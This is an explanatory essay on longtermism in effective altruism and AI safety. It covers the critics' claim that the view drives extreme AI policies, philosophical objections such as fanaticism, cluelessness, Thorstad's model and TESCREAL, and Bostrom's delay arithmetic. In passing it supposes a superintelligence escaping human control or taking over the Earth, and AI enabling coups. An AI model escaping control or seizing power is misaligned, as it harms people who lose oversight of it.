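# Longtermism in AI safety and effective altruism: its critics, its prevalence and its influence on policy proposals

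## What the claim says and what evidence could settle it

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. It was named in 2017 and has since become one of the main ideas in two overlapping communities, effective altruism (EA) and AI safety. EA is a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good, and AI safety is the field that works to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Critics claim that an unusually large share of people in both communities hold a strong version of the view, and that it has led some of these people to propose extreme policies, up to an indefinite ban on advanced AI.

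Some of the critics are effective altruists, and others are well outside the movement. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that extreme optimism and extreme pessimism about AI both undermine its effective governance. It calls for attention to move from "longtermist abstractions" to accountability.

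### How the two communities grew together

In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can with Bernadette Young, who was then training as a physician. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. The two groups needed a common parent body and voted to name it the "Centre for Effective Altruism". In the United States the charity evaluator GiveWell was already comparing charities by how much good each dollar did.

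Worry about AI came from a neighbouring circle: the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking. The circles began to merge in the late 2000s, later helped by funding. Matthew Yglesias recounts in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* how GiveWell's founders set out to find cost-effective charities and met Dustin Moskovitz, who had made a fortune at Facebook. His funding then spread to larger questions, including human extinction. The grant-maker that grew out of this, Open Philanthropy, is now called Coefficient Giving.

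Effective altruists who went into global health or farm animal welfare joined existing movements, whereas AI safety developed more from within their own community. Thorburn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, trace the field's roots to mid-twentieth-century work on controlling machines, but say that members of the "rationality" and effective altruism communities make up a large part of it today. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes years of private discussion among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach.

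It has since become harder to say who counts as an AI safety person. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a safety centre at Berkeley in 2016, and in May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a statement on extinction risk signed by hundreds of AI professors and the leaders of major AI companies. Any count of how many "AI safety people" are longtermists will depend a good deal on whether it includes the signatories of such statements.

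### The terms

Before 2017, people with these concerns mostly used phrases like "interested in x-risk reduction", which MacAskill (2019), in *Longtermism*, found clumsy and too narrow. He had first proposed a strong definition of longtermism, on which long-run effects are the most important determinant of the value of our actions. In 2019 he used the word without a qualifier for a weaker view, and in 2021 he settled on the wording "a key moral priority of our time". He expected the weaker view to win wide support and the strong one to meet resistance. He compared the weaker view to environmentalism, whose supporters say that the environment matters, but not that it always matters most. A city that spends most of its budget on schools and roads but pays extra to bury nuclear waste safely for ten thousand years is longtermist in this weaker sense.

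Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in the choices that matter most. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and delivers much larger benefits there than in the near future. These decisions include which career a person picks and how a society spends money that isn't restricted to one cause. The far future begins at some surprisingly distant date, for instance a hundred years from now. They also defend a matching claim about what people ought to do.

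Their argument compares the lives a donation can save now with the number of people who may live in the future. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. One estimate they use gives 10¹⁴ future lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, and 10⁴⁵ if digital minds spread across the Milky Way. Even on the smaller estimate, $100 would do as much good as the bednets if it lowered the probability of imminent extinction by 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ (0.025 divided by 10¹⁴). A strong longtermist with a billion dollars to give might therefore fund defences against engineered pandemics ahead of malaria nets, even though the nets are far more certain to save lives.

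An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed everyone would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would not qualify if the rest recovered.

A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Two people who both answer "10%" may have different catastrophes or time frames in mind.

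Two views about whose interests count will come up throughout. A person-affecting view, as used here, counts the interests of people who already exist and gives no weight to bringing new people into existence. On this view a war that kills everyone is only slightly worse than a war that kills nearly everyone, because it adds only the last few deaths. An impersonal view also counts the lives of people who may or may not come to exist, depending on our choices. On that view the war with no survivors is enormously worse, since it also prevents every later generation. (The comparison goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit.)

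Someone can accept the impersonal view without accepting strong longtermism, because they may give future lives full weight and still doubt that anyone can predictably affect them. Some person-affecting views are also looser than the one defined here, and PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, lists research on whether longtermism holds under them.

### A far horizon and a near date

Longtermism is about how far into the future one's moral concern extends. It does not include a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, which people in the field call "timelines". Both longtermists and people who care only about those now alive may expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, within five years or only after 2100.

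In practice, many longtermists expect an AI catastrophe soon. Yglesias, writing in 2022, summarised their message as a significant chance of extinction within 20 to 40 years. He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose median date for transformative AI had moved from about 2050 to 2040 in the two years after her report. He argued that this forecast is controversial, but that adding that people should try hard to prevent extinction does not make it more controversial. Thorburn and colleagues object to the label "long term" for a similar reason, because loss of control over AI could do significant harm within a decade and may already have begun to. This matters for the critics' claim because people can fear a disaster in their own lifetime without holding any theory about distant generations.

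### Who holds the view, and what it would justify

The claim has four parts, and it fails if any one of them is false. They concern who holds the longtermist view (composition), what it justifies (implication), what people have proposed (conduct) and why they proposed it (cause).

The composition claim is that strong longtermists are more common in effective altruism and AI safety than among other AI researchers or the public. Testing it requires asking all of these groups the same question, which must be worded carefully. MacAskill reported a survey in which people rated the statement that people in the distant future matter just as much as those alive today, and he took the result as a sign of broad appeal. David Moss, a survey researcher, replied that such wording inflates agreement because few people like to say that anyone matters less, and because people tend to agree with propositions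 they have never thought about.

Someone can sincerely agree with that statement without accepting strong longtermism. To reach strong longtermism, MacAskill adds a moral theory that ranks actions impartially by their consequences, a rule for weighing uncertain outcomes, and the factual premises that the future is large and that people can affect it. Not all effective altruists accept the statement itself. One forum commenter told him that many people, including some at EA events, seemed to give future generations no value at all.

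Implication is the statement that the view justifies paying more for a given cut in risk. Suppose a policy costs living people the equivalent of *C* lives and lowers the probability of extinction by Δ*p*. With *N* people alive, the person-affecting test for accepting it is

Δ*p* × *N* > *C*

and the impersonal test is

Δ*p* × (*N* + *F*) > *C*

where *F* is the number of future people whose lives extinction would prevent. Take a policy that costs the equivalent of eight million lives in a world of eight billion. On the person-affecting test it must cut the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. With *F* at 10¹⁴, a cut of about one in 12.5 million is enough.

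The arithmetic depends on the disputable assumptions that future lives count in full and that the policy itself does no damage to the far future. The second is a strong assumption for a long ban, which might entrench a bad government. Longtermism can even support faster progress. MacAskill mentions the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks speeding up economic and technological progress is among the best ways to improve the long run.

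The two tests also agree when the stakes are high enough. A policy with the same cost that cut the risk by five percentage points would easily pass both. It is unclear how often the tests agree on real choices. In a comment on Scott Alexander's *Long-termism vs existential risk*, MacAskill said that "maybe" longtermists and people focused on the near term agree about what is best to do. He doubted it, and thought that any agreement could easily break down as more money arrived or the evidence changed.

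### What people proposed, and how extreme it was

The conduct link is the claim that people in these communities did propose extreme policies. It is the easiest of the four links to check because proposals are documented, but "extreme" needs a definition that does not depend on whether one likes the policy. "Slowing down" alone covers a wide range. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* uses the term for a general fall in funding, a shift of effort towards less risky work, and a halt to whole categories of research until there is strong confidence in their safety, which could mean a permanent end for some systems.

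Four measures can place a proposal on that range:

- Cost is what society gives up, whether in money or in medical advances that come later than they would have.
- Coercion is how far the policy relies on inspection, penalties or force, as opposed to voluntary agreement.
- Duration is how long it lasts. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives a usable definition of the far end: legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for over ten years longer than an unregulated market would, with no fixed and predictable expiry date. Such a pause need not last forever.
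- Reversibility is how easily a later government could lift the policy and recover what it cost.

A policy can do well on one measure and badly on another. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. That minimum is short, but the call set no maximum. A licensing law might cost little but involve a good deal of coercion. The same measures apply to policies that speed AI up or leave it alone. Those policies may do badly on reversibility, because if a superintelligent system escapes human control, no later government can reverse the decision to build it.

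### Whether the view was the reason

Cause is the claim that people proposed these policies because of strong longtermism. At least three other things could plausibly explain the proposals: a high p(doom), distrust of AI companies, and the ordinary caution that people apply to dangerous technology. Thorburn and colleagues think the main difference between people who worry about misaligned AI and people who worry about AI's present social harms is arguably the probability each assigns to AI that nobody can control. A Slow Boring column imagines researchers on a bednet programme discovering a malaria parasite that would probably wipe out humanity within a lifetime. It argues that they would need to convince others that the parasite was real, and that their philosophy of charity would hardly matter. But the column also reports that the forecaster Eli Lifland tested such arguments and concluded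 that the case for putting existential risk first does depend on counting future people.

Separating the explanations is hard because the same social circles spread both the moral view and the high estimates of risk. If supporters of a ban are longtermists more often than its opponents are, the difference could just reflect which forums they read. Better evidence would come from comparing people with the same p(doom) but different moral views, or from an experiment that changes the moral premise while keeping the probability fixed. One person can also have several motives. In April 2024, Matthew Barnett wrote in his *Quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum that his incomplete commitment to strong longtermism was one of five reasons he was more optimistic about AI and less inclined to support heavy regulation.

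Public statements have another weakness as evidence of motive. Alexander's post discussed which message to lead with, and some who replied agreed that the danger of extinction holds outsiders' attention better than philosophy does. Advocates who took that advice would talk to people about the survival of those people's families, whatever their own private reasons. Interviews and arguments inside the field are therefore a useful check on published documents.

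| Link | Evidence that can test it | Main weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Surveys that put the same questions to effective altruists, AI safety researchers, other AI researchers and the public | Wording shifts the answers, and those who reply may be untypical |
| Implication | Philosophical argument and formal models | Results depend on the probabilities and future populations that the modeller assumes |
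| Conduct | Policy papers, open letters and draft laws or treaties, rated on the four measures | One organisation's proposal is not the position of a whole field |
| Cause | Surveys that record moral views and p(doom) together, experiments, interviews, records of internal disputes | Moral views and risk estimates spread together, and stated reasons may be tactical |

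## The philosophical critics of longtermism and the replies

### The premises of strong longtermism

The bednet comparison in Greaves and MacAskill's paper depends on several separate premises. Most critics accept some of them and reject others.

1. The future is very large in expectation. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, Greaves and MacAskill point out, it has more than 200,000 years left. Earth could stay habitable for about a billion years, and stars will go on forming for trillions.
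2. A benefit counts equally whenever it occurs, and it is good for extra worthwhile lives to come about.
3. The value of an uncertain option is its expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results.
4. Some options open to people now change the far future in a predictable direction, for instance by making extinction less likely.

Together these support the claim that the best options today are those that do most for the far future. Moving from this claim about value to one about what people ought to do requires another premise. Greaves and MacAskill propose that when the stakes are high, people ought to choose something close to the best option, provided that no serious moral constraint forbids it and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They think today's big decisions about careers and charitable spending meet those conditions.

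People with a person-affecting view reject the premise about extra lives, and people who discount the future for its own sake reject equal weight across time. At a discount of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, which removes most of the argument's force. Many philosophers find such discounting hard to defend, because the date at which someone lives does not seem like a reason to care less about them. The critics in this section mostly object to the use of expected value, the claim to predict the far future, or the behaviour the argument might encourage, rather than to equal weight.

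### Whether it licenses extreme measures

Suppose an act would certainly kill a million people and would lower the probability of extinction by Δ*p*. If only expected lives matter, the act is worth doing whenever Δ*p* × *F* exceeds a million, where *F* is again the number of future people at stake. If *F* is 10¹⁴, a cut of just over one in a hundred million is enough. Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" is the usual starting point for much larger values, such as 10⁴⁵. At that value, a cut of just over 10⁻³⁹ is enough, which no evidence could distinguish from zero, so the same calculation could justify any harm to people alive today.

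Singer (2021), in *The Hinge of History*, warned that viewing today's problems in terms of extinction can make them seem almost negligible while justifying almost anything that improves the odds of survival. Peter Singer is a utilitarian whose work inspired much of effective altruism, and he worries about what people do with a goal of unlimited value, not about counting consequences. In the version published by Common Dreams (2021), he drew historical comparisons with Marx's vision of communism, which gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and the Nazis' "Thousand-Year Reich". He did not think any present exponent would countenance atrocities, but added that Marx had not foreseen terror in his name either.

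Singer credited the point to Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), Torres later asked "what exactly is off the table for protecting this future" if the end is a paradise of astronomical value. Torres's main example is a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong. When asked how many people are allowed to die to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work), Yudkowsky answered that enough people should survive to form a viable breeding population with a food supply, since there would then still be a chance of reaching the stars.

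Yudkowsky's answer makes sense only on an impersonal view, and is fair evidence that one prominent person has reasoned in the way the critics fear. It is weaker evidence about why he wants AI stopped, because someone nearly certain that AI would kill everyone could accept a risk of war solely to protect people alive today.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, argued in their 2021 paper "Democratising Risk" that few people outside the field share its dominant outlook. They called this outlook a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They worried that a small group with an unusual moral view would recommend exceptional measures on everyone's behalf, such as the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom discussed in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". This objection applies even if every longtermist is scrupulous,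 because it concerns who gets to decide. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from longtermist ethics, and the public to have a say in what is done about it.

Defenders of longtermism usually reply that longtermists can accept moral constraints like anyone else. Most people think it wrong to kill one patient so that a surgeon can give the organs to five others, and someone can agree while also believing that the far future matters most. MacAskill likewise said in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* that concern for future people does not justify violating the rights of present ones.

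Longtermists have to add this reply to their view, since nothing in the four premises produces a rule against killing. But the critics also add an assumption. The premises are about which outcomes are better, and they license atrocities only if people should always bring about the best outcome they can. Greaves and MacAskill's own claim about what people ought to do includes an exception for serious constraints.

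A critic might reply that this doesn't settle the matter, because many people who believe in moral constraints also think they give way when enough is at stake. They might kill one person to save a million, though not to save five. If the threshold is measured in expected lives, 10¹⁴ future people will exceed it in nearly every case. The constraint then holds only if it is absolute, or if tiny probabilities and people who may never exist cannot override it. The longtermist premises imply neither condition.

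Longtermists also appeal to moral uncertainty. A person who is unsure which moral theory is right should give some weight to theories that forbid killing the innocent, however good the results. But if they combine the theories by multiplying each one's stakes by their confidence in it, even 1% confidence in a theory that counts 10¹⁴ future lives will outweigh everything else. The reply works only with a method that limits how far one theory can override the others, for example by treating them as delegates who must bargain.

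A third defence comes from the record of people who thought that their ends justified their means. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critique of Torres, argues that human reason is fallible and that a person is far more likely to believe wrongly that a genocide is justified than to be right about it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed the underlying point formally. An expert who calculates a tiny probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. If *A* stands for "the argument is sound", the full probability of an event *X* is

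P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

and when the calculated figure is very small, the last term can easily be the largest.

Ord and his co-authors used this to question reassuring calculations about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. It applies just as well to a calculation in favour of an atrocity. Suppose someone works out that a massacre would cut extinction risk by one in a hundred million. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the reasoning is mistaken and the massacre would instead raise the risk by one in ten thousand, say by starting a war. The expected rise is then one in ten million, about ten times the promised cut. (These numbers are invented, but the structure is general.)

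Unlike the appeal to constraints, this defence follows from the longtermist premises, because a bad bet for the far future is bad by longtermist standards. But it doesn't rule out terrible acts, since the calculation would justify one if the evidence for it were strong enough. Brennan admits that effective altruists and rationalists struggle to name a principled place to "get off the crazy train", their phrase for no longer following an argument once its conclusions become monstrous.

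The conflict between helping people now and improving the long-term future may also rarely come up. The Prindle Institute (2022) suggests that for many people the best way to improve the long-term future may be to improve the present, since better educated people in juster societies will handle crises better. It quotes Singer making the similar point that helping people out of poverty may do as much good as anything else if this is a decisive century, and will have been worth doing if it isn't. This reply rests on the hope that the two aims will keep coinciding, which MacAskill himself doubted.

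Brennan's case is stronger on what longtermists have actually done. Most of the conduct Torres complains about is fundraising, lobbying governments and advising people on how to talk to journalists, which all movements do. Large effective altruist funders divide their money between causes that help people now and causes aimed at the future. Torres, one of longtermism's fiercest opponents, also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has written that humanity should slow or completely halt technological innovation. These measures would cost more and last longer than most proposals from longtermists.

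Other forms of consequentialism can also justify accepting mass deaths to reduce the risk of extinction. A consequentialist who cared only about the eight billion people alive today could accept hundreds of millions of deaths to lower that risk by ten percentage points. Strong longtermism extends this justification to extremely small cuts in risk, which is most worrying when the evidence is thin.

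Other defenders say that Torres attacks an outdated or distorted version of longtermism. HaydnBelfield, in *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, concedes that many of the criticisms of Bostrom are valid but thinks they do not apply to newer formulations such as Toby Ord's. *Remarks about longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Torres confuses longtermism with a form of technological utopianism, though it grants that some early proponents overemphasised the utopian part. Alice Crary's criticism in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* does not depend on that part. She calls the emphasis on existential dangers theoretically unjustified and morally damaging, and argues that even without this emphasis longtermism would be a poor guide to caring for future people.

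### Thorstad's objection

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad accepts nearly all of the longtermists' premises, including that actions should be judged by expected value, that future people matter as much as present ones, and that extra lives are good. He then shows that if extinction risk is high, work to reduce it can be much less valuable, though people usually take high risk as a reason to do that work.

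Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth *v*, and that every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only 4*v*, or four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999*v*.

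Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century goes up by *fr*. Survival secures this century's *v* plus the expected value of everything after it:

*v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*

The gain is the extra chance of survival times what survival is worth:

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The risk *r* cancels out because a higher *r* means that a given fractional cut removes more risk, but also that the future is shorter by the same proportion.

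With *r* = 20% and *f* = 10%, the risk this century falls from 20% to 18%. Survival is worth 5*v*, so the reduction is worth 0.02 × 5*v* = 0.1*v*, a tenth of a century, or about ten years of life for all of humanity. That is enormous by ordinary standards, but far less than 10¹⁴ lives. Thorstad agrees that such work may be well worth funding, possibly for its benefits to people alive today. An action that removed only a trillionth of the risk would be worth a trillionth of a century, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty could be worth more.

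One might prefer to measure cuts in risk in percentage points rather than fractions, since going from 20% to 10% is probably much harder than going from 2% to 1%. That measure makes things worse for the pessimist, because a one-point cut is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%.

Assuming that civilisation grows does not restore the astronomical figures either. If the value of each century rises in proportion to its number, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, the same 10% cut is worth 0.5*v* at a 20% risk. If value rises with the square of the number, the cut is worth 4.5*v* at a 20% risk and 49,950*v* at 0.2%. Faster growth therefore increases the value of the cut most when risk is low. If every century has equal value, cutting the risk by 10% in all of them, which nobody knows how to do, gains only five-ninths of *v* when the risk starts at 20%.

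The longtermist's best answer is to deny that the risk stays constant. Carl Sagan, the astronomer, thought that a civilisation passes through a dangerous period when its technology outruns its wisdom, and is much safer if it survives. Philosophers call this the "time of perils" hypothesis. Let the dangerous period last *N* centuries at risk *r*, after which the risk drops to a much lower level *s*. A safe future is then worth *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*, and Thorstad shows that the gain from cutting this century's risk becomes

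*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

The part before the plus sign is never more than *v*. The rest can be very large, because it includes the value of the safe future, but it shrinks quickly as *N* grows. With a risk of 20% during the dangerous period and a 10% cut this century, the gains are as follows.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
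|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

So the hypothesis can restore very high values only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend with one who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first should spend heavily on survival. The second is almost sure to die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

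He examines three reasons for thinking that the danger will end and finds none convincing. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains how this would cut the risk many times over. Greater unity might be the mechanism, but some nations already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so uniting them with everyone else could make extinction at most twenty times as important to them.

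Leopold Aschenbrenner has an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this model among the best arguments available. But in the model consumption drives the risk, whereas the risks pessimists fear most, engineered pandemics and AI, come from technology. The result also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, and pessimists complain that societies don't.

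Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. A small colony on Mars would offer little protection from a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

Thorstad leaves aside the argument that matters most to AI safety. Many people in that field think a well-designed superintelligence would end the time of perils, perhaps because a single power would control civilisation and could manage every other danger. He mentions this in a footnote and says it raises too many questions for one paper. His objection is therefore incomplete against the longtermists that critics of AI safety have in mind, but it does show how much these longtermists rely on one contested prediction about what AI will do for the world if it goes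 well.

They can also reply that they don't need to be confident in it. Suppose the danger lasts two centuries and the risk afterwards is one in a million per century. The 10% cut is then worth about 16,000*v*, and someone who thinks this scenario is only 1% likely should still value the cut at about 160*v*. The arithmetic is sound, but the astronomical value now comes from a scenario that is unlikely but would make the cut extremely valuable.

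### Cluelessness and fanaticism

Cluelessness is the problem that nobody can predict the effects of an action over such spans of time. Some of this uncertainty is harmless. Helping a stranger across the road might change which children are born a century later, but the change is as likely to be good as bad, so the possibilities cancel out. In the 2016 paper "Cluelessness", Greaves argued that the hard cases have systematic reasons on both sides and no sensible way to weigh them. For example, a halt to AI research might give safety work time to catch up, or it might hand the lead to a less careful government. We can't assume these outcomes are equally likely, and it is hard to justify any particular probability for either.

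Safety research can increase the risks it is meant to reduce. Thorstad recounts that leading pessimists, including Ord, think it would be a mistake to research technology for deflecting large asteroids away from the Earth, because its military and mining uses are more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it. Some of the people most worried about AI may also have helped start the race to develop it, which they now want to slow. Torres argues in the Truthdig article that longtermists helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI, and notes that Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in DeepMind.

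Longtermists reply that extinction is unusually predictable in its long-term effects. Most effects of an action fade or get lost among others, but an extinct species stays extinct, so preventing extinction this century would certainly change the far future. They also point out that the same problem applies to every action. Handing out bednets has unknown effects on the population and politics of the next millennium, so if ignorance of distant effects counted against an action, it would count against handing out bednets too.

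The point about extinction is a good reason to think that preventing it would have lasting effects, but it doesn't show that a particular donation or treaty makes extinction less likely. People disagree most about whether a policy would raise or lower the risk when the policy concerns AI. Donors who care mainly about living people have a reason to buy bednets that doesn't depend on their effects in the year 3000.

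The fanaticism objection is that tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs dominate every decision. Saving a million people for certain ranks below a 10⁻²⁰ chance of creating 10⁴⁵ lives, because the gamble is worth 10²⁵ lives in expectation. In the extreme version, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", a stranger with no evidence promises an astronomical reward for the contents of someone's wallet. If the promised reward is large enough, handing over the contents seems to have the higher expected value.

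One remedy for fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But if each puff of smoke from a factory had a one in a billion chance of killing someone, the owner could then ignore the risk from every puff, even though a billion puffs would kill about one person on average. Another remedy is to cap how much value any outcome can have, but then further lives implausibly add almost nothing once an outcome is near the cap. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any rule for ranking gambles must let tiny chances of vast payoffs dominate, pass up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a slight increase in risk, or rank some options inconsistently. The first of these, fanaticism, counts against the longtermist argument, but avoiding it means accepting one of the other two.

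A more practical reply is that the probabilities are not tiny. Brennan says no significant number of people have reorganized their lives around a one in a billion chance that AI arrives in the next two centuries. People who worry about AI generally expect it soon, and philosophers in these circles treat Pascal's mugging as a paradox to be solved.

This is true of the danger but less true of what one person can do about it. Someone may think that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and still have only a minute chance of preventing it with a donation. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that giving $100 to reduce extinction risk does more good than spending it on bednets if it cuts the risk by 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, and numbers that small make people suspicious. The problem is smaller for governments. A law or treaty that binds every AI company could plausibly change the risk by whole percentage points,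 so its supporters can argue for it without relying on minute probabilities. The charge of fanaticism has more force against the case for individual donations than against the case for a pause.

### The TESCREAL history

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru criticise longtermism as one of a group of related ideologies. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for the group, which consists of transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to re-engineer human beings. Extropianism was an early organised form of transhumanism, singularitarians expect machine intelligence to transform the world suddenly, and modern cosmists hope to spread new kinds of minds through space. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, argues that the values behind much of the drive to build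 AGI go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that attitudes such as racism and ableism remain widespread among the people building it.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, describes how they reached this conclusion. They used primary sources by leading figures in the movement to build AGI, investigative reporting on projects and funding links between organisations, and secondary literature on the history of eugenics and transhumanism. These are normal methods for a historian of ideas, and they reveal real connections. Yudkowsky took part in the Extropian movement before founding Rationalism, and Bostrom's institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

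Shared founders and texts show where a movement's ideas came from, but not what its present members believe. None of the three methods samples ordinary members. Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone working towards AGI holds these views, but maintain that the ideologies drive the race to build it. That could be true if a few founders and funders have enough influence, but it wouldn't show how common strong longtermism is in AI safety.

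Torres has also changed the definition of a member. The 2023 article first describes a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, then as anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. Under the looser definition, a person who gives to malaria charities through an effective altruist group and reads LessWrong would qualify, whatever they think about future generations. Torres's later defence, *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, requires members to believe that humanity ought to create a new posthuman species. This clearer test would exclude people who want AI stopped so that human life can go on much as it is.

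Brennan accepts that the concept has some use, because people who argue about AI in Silicon Valley often share assumptions that an outsider would find startling, such as the belief that minds descended from ours should spread to other stars. Similarly, Republicans and Democrats disagree about most things, but a medieval peasant would notice that both believe in elections and free speech. Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a conversation as the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

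Gebru and Torres trace both the push to accelerate AI and the alarm about it to the same ideas. The investor Marc Andreessen opposes slowing AI down and, as Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* reports, has called himself both an accelerationist and a "TESCREAList". Yudkowsky wants AI research halted indefinitely. Torres counts both men as products of one worldview. A shared worldview might explain why both think AI will decide the fate of civilisation, but not why one wants a ban and the other wants no limits. The obvious candidate for explaining that disagreement is p(doom), since Andreessen thinks catastrophe very unlikely and Yudkowsky thinks it nearly certain.

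### Accountability and the newer longtermist priorities

Some critics, including Loi and his co-authors at AlgorithmWatch, ask for accountability now without offering a theory of longtermism's origins or ethics. Gebru and Torres similarly argue that a company that describes its work as protecting humanity's future can present itself as a safety organisation while it releases unsafe products and concentrates power. They prefer systems with a defined purpose because engineers can test those, while nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do everything.

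This complaint has force whatever one thinks about future people, since a long-term mission does not excuse present harm. It is less clear that a focus on catastrophe draws attention away from accountability, since rules on testing and inspection could serve both.

Some longtermists have changed their priorities. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, MacAskill argued that longtermists had concentrated too much on whether humanity survives and too little on how good the future will be if it does. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but would then achieve only 10% of the value it could. Making survival certain would add 2% of the best possible value (0.2 × 0.1), while making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (0.8 × 0.9). It is much less obvious how to improve the future in this way than how to prevent a pandemic, so cluelessness is a more serious problem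 here.

Others have turned to the concentration of power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could allow a small group to seize a state, because the group would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. Permanent dictatorship was always an existential risk by definition, but it has become more central to longtermist thinking.

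This change makes it harder to predict which policies a longtermist will support. An international body strong enough to enforce an indefinite ban on AI might also be strong enough to impose lasting tyranny, so a longtermist who fears that outcome has reason to oppose it. The same fear is a reason not to let one company or government reach superintelligence first. It also complicates the best-known answer to Thorstad. If AI is to end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single controlling power, the event that would make the future safe looks very much like the one these longtermists are trying to prevent.

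## How long a delay each moral view would accept

Delaying advanced AI is a good test of how far the impersonal and person-affecting views differ in practice, because the benefit and the main harm of a delay can both be counted in lives. A delay may lower the chance that AI kills everyone, but it also postpones any benefits of AI. If AI would cure most diseases, people will die waiting for the cures.

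### Bostrom's ten million years

Bostrom (2003) begins *Astronomical Waste* by arguing that, with very advanced technology, the accessible part of the universe could support an enormous number of happy lives, and that each year of delay in settling it loses some of them. A utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, therefore seems to have strong reason to speed up technological development.

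Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. Such a delay would lose a tiny share of the future, far less than an existential catastrophe, which would lose nearly all of it. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

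The figure is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the settled future would last *L* years and produce value at a steady rate. A delay of *T* years loses the fraction *T*/*L* of that value, and a cut of Δ*p* in the risk gains the fraction Δ*p*. The delay is worth accepting when

*T* < Δ*p* × *L*

If *L* is at least a billion years, one percentage point is worth at least 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years, or ten million years.

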